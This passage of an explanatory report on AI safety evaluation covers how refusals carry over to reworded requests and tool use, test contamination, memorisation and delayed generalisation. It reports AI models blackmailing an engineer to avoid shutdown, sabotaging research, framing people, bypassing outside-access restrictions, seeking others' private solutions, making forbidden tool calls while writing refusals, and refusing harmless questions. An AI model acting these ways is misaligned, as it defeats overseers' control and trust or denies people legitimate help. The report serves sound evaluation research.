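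The lack of correlation between the nine-test average and the new test depends on which models are included. The τ was 0.467 on ten models, none from the Qwen 3.5 family, that also appear on another leaderboard, HELM Safety. The 0.670 for refusal tests (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.84) is therefore more useful. Old refusal tests predicted fairly well which models would do better on new harmful requests.

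Models can keep the same safety ranking while all of them get worse, and *SSP-Bench* is less informative about that decline. Its system deliberately selects hard items that separate the models, so the failure rates don't estimate how often models would fail on ordinary harmful requests. Its absolute scores also conflict. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, has a safety rate of 85.5% in one table and 13.5% in another.

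Some models, however, score well in both tables. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved safely on more than 99% of the new requests, and GPT-5 mini on about 97%. A model can score this well by refusing too readily. Claude 3.5 Haiku also refused about a third of harmless questions that touched on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 mini refused only about 7% of them, so general caution explains less of its good result on new harmful requests.

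### From words to actions

*SSP-Bench* also has a privacy test that changes the task as well as the wording. Each item gives the model a document containing invented personal details and a task to perform on it. GPT-5 mini revealed none of the targeted details when asked for a database query, but revealed them in 93.4% of cases when asked to paraphrase the document. Microsoft's Phi-4 revealed them in 0.1% of cases when redacting and 99.6% when paraphrasing. Whether a paraphrase counts as a leak depends on who asks for it, since a doctor may want the details included. Still, an evaluator who tested only database queries would not have learned that GPT-5 mini usually reveals the same details when paraphrasing.

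For many current products, the most important change of task is from answering questions to taking actions. An agent is a model that can use software tools by issuing tool calls, which are structured instructions that make a program do something, such as send a payment or open a patient's record.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether a model that refuses a request in chat also refuses to carry it out with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that asked for protected data or lacked a required approval. The last two columns of the table show how the results changed with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

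| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | With a neutral system prompt | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B had nearly the highest refusal rate in chat and by far the worst record with tools. Command R 7B seems the safest mainly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

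The prompts for models with tools mention the tools by name, which weakens this comparison because the wording changes along with the task. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts and safety policies identical and still found that access to tools caused failures in models that had complied with the policies in text. Tools themselves therefore seem to make a difference, though the 10% to 52% in Gupta and colleagues' data may partly reflect the wording.

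Those five models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that a model sometimes makes a forbidden tool call and also writes a refusal. A test that scored only the text would record such runs as safe. The combination still occurred 219 times in about 4,500 runs when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. GPT-5.2 was the extreme case, with 79% of its written refusals accompanying a forbidden call when its instructions encouraged tool use.

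Cartagena and Teixeira counted any forbidden attempt, and they acknowledge that a model may sometimes have made an exploratory call before deciding to refuse. But exploration is a less likely explanation for most of the 219 cases, because 167 of them involved just one call.

Their results also show that a model can get a good safety score by doing nothing. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each model was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Making Claude more willing to use tools could therefore remove much of its advantage, even if it still distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones equally well.

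Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation in their five models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes while processing text. Earlier researchers had found a pattern in these numbers that is linked to refusing. In four of the five models the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Gupta and colleagues then strengthened the pattern to its level in chat. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools. A weaker tendency to refuse therefore explains part of the failure, but strengthening that tendency did little to make models choose safe calls over unsafe ones.

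### When safety training covers only chat

Another explanation is that developers trained the models to behave well in chat but rarely when using tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reaches this conclusion about Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional workplace scenarios, these models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all their safety training consisted of chat without tools. Anthropic had found this sufficient for models that people used mostly for chat, but the scenarios required a model to act.

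Kutasov and colleagues attribute the problem largely to the gap in safety training. They also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training in other skills. In either case, more reinforcement learning should have made the models' behaviour worse, but it improved during that training.

The researchers first tried to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct by training it on scenarios like those in the test. Before this training, its average rate of misconduct was 22% across three test scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these to about 1%.

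Those scores overstated the improvement. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which placed the model in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike those in its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audits. Still, training on scenarios like the test's can improve the score while making it a worse predictor of behaviour elsewhere, which is a form of evaluation decay.

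The same research is good evidence that safe behaviour can carry over to a new kind of task. Kutasov and colleagues wrote a set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The model has no tools and faces no temptation itself. Training on these chats improved scores in the three scenarios as much as training on the test-like examples had, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary chat training. This also substantially reduced misconduct in the scenarios, even though the chat requests did not need the tools.

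Chat training can therefore improve agents' behaviour, and its content seems to matter more than its format. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, misconduct rose to 19%, almost its original level.

These experiments used Anthropic's own models in simulated settings. Anthropic (2026) later ran new simulations on models from six developers to look for four kinds of failure. In some of these failures, a model carries out a user's harmful request, and in others it pursues its own aims.

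### A model that kept trying

Tests can also miss behaviour because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

On one task, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on required submitting them to a public code repository. After trying for about an hour, the model got past restrictions on outside access and posted the results to the repository. On another task, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted.

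Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met such a restriction, so a test that ended soon after the first obstacle would have shown little difference between them and the new model. Test length would matter even if a model's tendencies stayed constant. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, a 20-step test would show one only 2% of the time, but a 2,000-step job would contain at least one 86% of the time. OpenAI's model was probably harder to test than this example suggests, because the behaviour appeared after ordinary attempts had failed.

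Longer tests would also have needed a different way of scoring, because many safety controls judge one action at a time. OpenAI found that a series of individually acceptable actions could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, so a scorer has to consider the whole series and what it is leading to.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the missed cases to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

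By September OpenAI had paused development for the second time in three months. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it stopped training its latest models after agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. The second pause is a reason not to treat OpenAI's July statement as a lasting result, though it does not show that the July repairs failed, because it may have concerned different models. The July account establishes that the company's evaluations missed the behaviours it describes, but it gives no failure rates.

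### Narrow items or missing coverage

An evaluator who finds such a failure has to decide whether the test's items are too narrow or the test leaves out a whole kind of task. Rewording the items can help show which. If a model refuses the original requests but complies with reworded versions, the items were too narrow, as they were in AdvBench and HarmBench. The Aithos items were also too narrow, but their published wording made some models look worse rather than better. More varied wording would improve these tests without changing the tasks they cover.

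Rewording a chat test would not have revealed what OpenAI's model did after an hour of failed attempts, because no chat item gives a model an hour, tools and an obstacle. Claude 4's misconduct in the workplace scenarios also came from a gap in coverage, this time in the safety training. Gupta and colleagues' results are harder to classify because their prompts changed in both wording and task, but the experiment with identical prompts suggests that missing coverage was at least part of the cause.

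Both problems affect some models more than others. GPT-5 mini stayed safe on nearly all of the newly written requests in *SSP-Bench*, and a safety reminder reduced Gemma-3-27B's unsafe calls to 3% of the requests it had refused in chat. Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest example of a model unaffected by wording, with no violations in about 20,000 runs of the insider-trading scenario across 201 prompts. Yet the same model had a misconduct rate of 22% in Anthropic's three scenarios before the extra training. None of the insider-trading prompts had given it an opportunity to blackmail anyone.

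## How does memorised test material distort results?

A model may pass a test item because that item was in its training data. If the model has memorised the item, storing that example instead of a rule that also covers others, the result gives little information about how it will behave on new inputs. Researchers define and measure memorisation in several ways, and their choice affects which tests count as contaminated.

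### Two definitions of memorisation

The easier definition to apply concerns what a model can reproduce. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a text extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model produces it exactly when given *k* tokens that immediately precede it in the training data. The model must choose the most probable token at every step. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable.

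Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measure how much better models do on an example because it was in their training data:

mem(*x*) = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

Performance here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. Training separate models for every document would take far too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models trained on any given document and the other 300 did not, so the team could score every document with the same 400 models.

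Text can be extractable without being memorised in this counterfactual sense. If 50 websites carry the same document, leaving one copy out of training changes the model little, because the other 49 remain. Among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorisation. Extraction, by contrast, rises with repetition.

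A model can also complete a predictable text that was not in its training data, such as a list of even numbers. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of texts from a dataset that its developers had not used for training, and it completed about 6% of them exactly. Most of these were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. A model of similar size that was trained on the dataset completed 40%.

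In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, collected the texts it could complete, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted texts. When they also deleted passages that partly matched, the share fell to about 1%, which suggests that near-copies and fragments accounted for most of the earlier completions.

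Conversely, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which a simple statistical test could identify a model's training texts very reliably, scoring 0.97 out of 1, although none of the texts could be extracted. A model may therefore do better on a multiple-choice question after training on it, even if it cannot recite the question.

The counterfactual sense is the relevant one for interpreting a test score, because it measures how much the exposure changed the result. The comparison should leave out every copy of the item, because if it left out only one, an item on 50 websites would appear to have had no effect.

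### Why models memorise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that a perfect score on training data is little evidence that a model will do well on new data. The researchers gave the images in a dataset random labels, so that a photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck". Neural networks, the kind of program on which language models are based, still learned every label, with no change to the training settings. On new images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing.

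Memorising real examples, unlike memorising random labels, can help a network handle new inputs. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argued that it may even be necessary for the best results, because real data include many rare kinds of case with very few examples of each. For instance, one photograph of an unusual dog breed is too little data to learn a general rule for the breed, but a network that memorises it may recognise the next dog like it. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports the argument with experiments in which memorised images significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. A model's memory of a test item may therefore still improve its score on a slightly altered version, which complicates the evaluator's task.

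Carlini and colleagues then measured what makes text extractable from language models. They used the GPT-Neo family, which has a public 825-gigabyte training set and ranges from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share of their sample by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of times a text was repeated. For the largest model, it was 33% when the prompt contained 50 tokens of context and 65% when it contained 450, so a test that uses short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorised. The sample deliberately included many long and repeated texts, so these percentages don't apply to the whole training set, for which Carlini and colleagues put the largest model's share at 1% or more.

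Much larger models can memorise much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two entire novels almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study covered only 14 books, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation varied widely between books and between models. Still, a test item is usually far shorter than a novel, so there is less text to memorise.

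### How much fits in a model

Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a string carries 704 bits. Because random strings contain no pattern to learn, any success in predicting them must come from memory.

A trained model gives each token a probability, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the number of bits someone with the model would still need to record the token. Without the model, each token takes 11 bits. The difference, added up over the dataset, is the amount memorised. Morris and colleagues increased the number of strings until this total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models averaged 3.51 bits for 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for 32-bit ones, so doubling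 the precision added little. They call these measurements lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

Other measurements give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) put the limit at 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data method on another set of small models and got about 0.78 bits per parameter, which it presents as the storage achieved, not an upper limit.

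In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenged the earlier linear estimates more fundamentally in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, attributing them to short training and limited tuning. They looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall every fact in a random set, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. Across sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width.

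This does not mean that storage per parameter grows exponentially, because width is not the same as total size. The study's models also contain a table with a row for every entity and relation, which grows with the number of facts. Each parameter can hold only a fixed number of bits, so a model's total storage can't keep growing faster than its total size. But the study shows that longer training and more careful tuning can reveal capacity that earlier experiments missed, so 3.6 bits per parameter is best treated as a result for one kind of training.

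Under any of these capacity estimates, a model has room to memorise a whole safety test. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. That is about 0.002 bits per token for 15 trillion tokens of training text, so the model can't memorise most of what it trains on. But a safety test with 500 items, each taking 1,000 bits to store, would need only 500,000 bits. About 140,000 parameters could store that, which is less than 0.002% of the model. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the test would fit easily. Whether the model memorises it depends on how often the items occur in training, and when.

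### How test items reach a model

Test material reaches a model most directly through a web crawl, the automated copying of web pages from which developers assemble pre-training data. Test makers often publish their items in plain text so that others can use them, and some also publish model replies. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the public files of JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to attacks, and found 1,803 replies that attackers had obtained from four models. The files mark 940 of these as successful attacks and include the full harmful output, such as phishing instructions. Publication does not establish that any developer trained on the replies.

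Papers, blog posts and software projects also reproduce test items. A developer who excludes the original files may miss these copies, particularly if the author has changed the layout or quoted only part of an item. Developers usually search for runs of text that appear in both the test and the training data. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4's developers looked for matches of 50 characters, and Llama 3's for matches of eight tokens.

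Overlap searches can miss test material in synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If that model has memorised a test item, it may reproduce the content in new words. Liu and colleagues built training sets that shared no run of text long enough for the search to detect with a target text, and still got models to complete the target exactly. They designed the sets to evade the search, so the experiment does not show how often this happens by accident.

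Fine-tuning is a fourth route. A team that wants its model to refuse more reliably may collect published harmful prompts, or write new ones in the same style, and train the model on them. Training on the new prompts can raise the score in much the same way as memorising test items, even though those prompts are not strictly part of the test.

Finally, a model with web access can look up the answer during the test without having memorised anything. This can happen on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, because its answers have leaked onto the web. In its technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores after an improved check found unintended solutions. In a run with several agents working together, the check flagged 11 problems. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran these problems, the model still solved eight, and the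 score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The leaks had therefore raised the score by about three problems, not 11. For a single-agent run, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That correction may be too large, since the model might have solved some of them without help. Cleaning the training data would not have prevented either case, so the evaluator has to control what the model can access during the test.

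### What exposure does to a capability test

The best evidence comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) deliberately put test items into training data. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They randomly assigned items from several knowledge and reasoning tests to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller tests. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between exposed and unexposed items is an effect of the exposure. Comparing the two therefore gives an estimate of how the models would have performed on the exposed items had they never seen them, and doesn't require training hundreds of models.

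In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. The gain hardly carried over to items that had not appeared in training. Performance on these unseen items improved slightly on one test and in some settings of another, but it fell on WinoGrande, a test of choosing the right word to complete a sentence.

Results on WinoGrande also show that contamination can lower a score. Wei and colleagues inserted some items into the training data as sentences with the blank filled in and others as multiple-choice questions. The models did worse on inserted items tested in the other format than on items they had never seen. For the multiple-choice items, accuracy fell further as the number of copies rose.

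Training on paraphrased material had mixed effects. A model trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply the personal details in them, but a model trained on paraphrased exam questions failed the original questions. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a paraphrase in the training data is harmless, or that it distorts results as much as an exact copy would.

The effect of a leak also depended on the size of the training set, the size of the model and when in training the leak occurred. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, so a single copy among the trillions of tokens used for a commercial model may do little. But larger models memorised items after fewer repetitions. When Wei and colleagues inserted the material only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model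 memorised more than when they spread it throughout. They did not test fine-tuning, but it comes after pre-training, so test items used there may have an especially strong effect.

Outside controlled experiments, the causes of a distorted score are harder to separate. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives both leakage into training data and faulty test items as reasons for abandoning a widely used coding test. A faulty item that rejects correct solutions lowers the score, while a leak usually raises it, so readers can't work out the size of either effect from the total score alone.

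If the test is for a dangerous capability, contamination usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is. That can lead a developer to restrict the model unnecessarily.

### A test with 30% memorised items

Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test's items and always passes them. On fresh items of the same kind it would pass 80%. If the memorised items are no easier or harder than the rest, its score is

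0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 80% = 86%

The score is only six points too high, because the model would have passed most of the memorised items anyway. But that is enough to place it above a better model that has a true pass rate of 84% and never saw the test items.

If *c* is the share of test items a model has memorised and *p* is its true pass rate, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. The observed failure rate is (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*), so memorising 30% of the items hides 30% of the failures, whatever the true pass rate.

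| True pass rate | Score with 30% memorised | True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 86% | 20% | 14% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 1% | 0.7% |

When a model passes almost every item, memorised items barely change its score, but they distort its measured failure rate by the same proportion as at lower scores. They also distort the upper bound given by the rule of three. If a model passes all 500 items but has memorised 150 of them, only 350 provide evidence about fresh inputs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 0.86%.

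An evaluator who knows *c* can reverse the calculation: (0.86 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.80. This assumes the memorised items are typical. The model would score 100% if they included every item it would otherwise fail, and 80%, the same as without memorisation, if they included none of those items.

### Why behaviour tests are harder to correct

Whether memorised items make a behaviour test's score too high or too low depends partly on the replies that accompanied them in training. If the training data paired harmful requests with refusals, the model may learn to refuse those requests but few others. The closest experimental evidence is Anthropic's finding, described in the previous section, that training on scenarios similar to a test's improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. This is good evidence about similar items, but it does not isolate the effect of exact copies.

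The evidence about safeguards is weaker. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a program for detecting attacks on language models, got a perfect score on a test whose items overlap with public data. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, but a perfect score could also mean that the test was easy, and the paper is promoting a rival detector.

Training data may instead contain examples of the bad behaviour. Pre-training on the JailbreakBench files, for instance, could teach a model to comply with harmful requests, and the Aithos Foundation suspects that the published insider-trading prompt has a similar effect. Neither case establishes that exposure caused a model to misbehave, and later safety training might remove any such tendency.

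Exposure to test material may also have no effect on a model's results. A prompt published without a reply gives the model no example of how to respond, and the effects of dilution and timing in *Hubble* suggest that a model could completely forget a few copies seen early in training. But the *Hubble* evidence comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the paper included no tests of refusal.

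Researchers could use the same random design to tell these possibilities apart. They would assign harmful requests to four groups: absent from the training data, present without a response, present with a refusal, and present with a harmful answer. They would then give the model its usual safety training and compare its refusal rates across the groups.

Without such a measurement, an evaluator who knows that 30% of a refusal test has leaked still can't correct its score. A model that refuses 80% of fresh requests would score 86% if it had learned to refuse every leaked item, 80% if the leak had no effect, and 56% if it had learned to comply with every leaked item.

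## What is delayed generalisation, and can it overturn an earlier result?

A network that has memorised its training examples may still learn the general rule if training continues. In some experiments, the network learned the rule long after it had got every training example right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking. Anyone who tested such a network during the delay would have seen it fail on new inputs, but that result would no longer have held after further training.

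### A thousand steps to memorise, a million to generalise

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round after 96, as a clock does after 12. In this arithmetic, 5 divided by 3 is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 97 + 5. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to infer everything about the numbers from the equations.

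There are 9,312 such equations, since nothing can be divided by 0. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half and held out the rest. The network had about 400,000 parameters, more than enough to memorise 4,656 equations. It got nearly all of these right in fewer than 1,000 training steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the parameters. On the held-out half, it did barely better than guessing until about step 100,000 and was close to perfect only near step one million.

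A network's loss measures its error, and it grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. In this run, the held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. Many practitioners stop training when held-out loss starts to rise, which would have ended this run long before the network generalised.

Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late generalisation can begin, so such a long delay is unusual even for these tasks. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When a network learning to combine permutations trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. On one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never generalised within the steps allowed, even with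 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues also tried several changes to the training method, and weight decay helped most. It more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter then stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero, so weight decay favours solutions that fit the data with small parameters.

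### How a network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each epoch, or full pass through the training data, updated the weights once. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

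The finished network adds by rotation, turning each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the angles of *a* and *b* using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. It gives each possible answer *c* a raw score, or logit, based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

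With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score only about 1.4, largely because it scores −0.99 at *k* = 35.

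Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything except those five cut its loss by 70%.

They then used the five frequencies to look back over the training run for progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump in performance. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it measures how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network does from memory.

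| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Restricted loss starts to fall; excluded loss rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling; excluded loss levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the held-out loss stayed flat while the network developed the mechanism that later solved the task. Held-out accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

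An evaluator could not have used these measures to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the finished network, so nobody could have calculated restricted loss at epoch 5,000. They also say they cannot predict when a jump will happen. The measures may not work on another network that learns the same sums, because *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms.

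In at least one setting, the smooth internal change before a jump helped cause the jump and wasn't just a symptom of whatever did. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) tested this by pausing training after 5,000 steps, rotating the network's internal representations of its inputs towards a target arrangement, and resuming. In five runs, this shortened the delay before the jump by a median factor of 2.2. In a further 20 runs, rotating towards the target shortened it by a factor of 2.4, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction shortened it by a factor of only 1.1.

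The same study found that networks that happened to start closer to the target generalised sooner. Networks with twice the initial alignment needed only a fifth to a sixth as many steps. Some forecasting may therefore be possible when researchers know in advance what solution the network will reach, but they rarely know this for a safety behaviour.

### Why the general rule can win, and lose again

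Nanda and colleagues describe how the rule replaced memorisation, but a network that already gets every training example right has no obvious reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer one. Training with weight decay minimises the sum of two terms:

total loss = prediction loss + (*α*/2) × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the overall size of the parameters, and *α* sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit, meaning a mechanism inside the network, is efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. Suppose a memorising circuit and a general one both fit the training data, and the general one is more efficient but slower to learn, so the network memorises first. Once the general circuit exists, training can reduce the total loss further by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one,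 and held-out accuracy rises.

Whether the general circuit is more efficient than memorisation depends on the size of the dataset. Memorising each additional example requires larger parameters, whereas a general rule already covers new examples. To use invented numbers, if memorising takes one unit of parameter size per example and the rule takes 1,400 units in total, memorising is more efficient with 1,000 examples and the rule is more efficient with 4,000. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size. Their measurements fit this account, since networks that could only memorise needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general circuit did not.

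The theory predicts that generalisation can be reversed. Varma and colleagues took networks that had fully generalised and continued training them on a smaller part of the same data. When that part was well below the critical size, accuracy on the other examples fell from 100% to nearly zero. They call this "ungrokking". Forgetting usually involves training on something new, but they only removed examples. The size at which accuracy collapsed was almost the same at every strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because stronger weight decay penalises both circuits alike.

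Near the critical size, networks can get stuck between the two states. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling held-out accuracy, such as 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for a long time, in some cases millions of epochs, before they generalised fully. A long plateau at middling accuracy therefore doesn't prove that learning has finished.

### Explaining the delay without weight decay

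Power and colleagues saw delayed generalisation in a million-step run without weight decay, so the explanation can't be only that weight decay favours efficient circuits. Varma and colleagues accept this and suggest that some other feature of training also favours them.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a change in how a network learns. Features are the quantities a network computes from its input on the way to an answer. In "lazy" training, these hardly change from their random starting values, and the network learns only new ways to combine them. That can be enough to fit the training examples, but if the starting features suit the task badly, the network performs poorly on other inputs. It then generalises only after the features themselves change, which Kumar and colleagues call the rich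 regime.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant, which keeps training lazy for longer, lengthened the delay. A small one removed it, even in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking with no weight decay while the parameters grew, so grokking doesn't require the parameters to shrink. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two accounts by treating weight decay as something that can trigger or speed up the move out of lazy training.

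It was still unclear why many networks never generalise without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by multiplying all its logits by the same factor, which raises its confidence without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that training soon consists mostly of this scaling, which delays generalisation.

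Eventually the network can stop learning altogether because of rounding. To turn logits into probabilities, the computer raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. In the common 32-bit number format, adding 0.00000004 to 1 gives exactly 1. That number is about e^−17, so once the right answer's logit is 17 higher than another answer's, including the other answer can leave the total unchanged. When this happens for all the other answers, the computer calculates a loss of zero and the network learns almost nothing more from that example.

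Prieto and colleagues confirmed this with two fixes. They replaced the probability formula with one less prone to rounding errors, which let networks grok without weight decay. They also removed the part of each update that only scales the parameters, which eliminated the delay, and one network reached 100% held-out accuracy within 400 steps.

| Account | What it explains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
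| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | Why a general rule displaces memorisation, and why too little data reverses this | Grokking without weight decay |
| Lazy to rich training (Kumar and colleagues) | Why the delay can occur while parameters grow, and why output scale controls it | Why deeper networks often need weight decay to generalise |
| Numerical stability (Prieto and colleagues) | Why networks without weight decay often get stuck, and how to remove the delay | Why the change is so sudden |

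These accounts are largely compatible, and each has experimental support. But *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mechanism as unsettled. The researchers split a modular arithmetic table into training and held-out data in a way that preserved the table's symmetry, and held-out performance never recovered. Longer training therefore doesn't guarantee generalisation, even on the kind of task that made grokking famous.

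### Does it happen in language models?

Power's network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand equations. A large language model usually trains on most of its pre-training text about once, and that text covers many skills, so there is no single moment at which the model has memorised everything.

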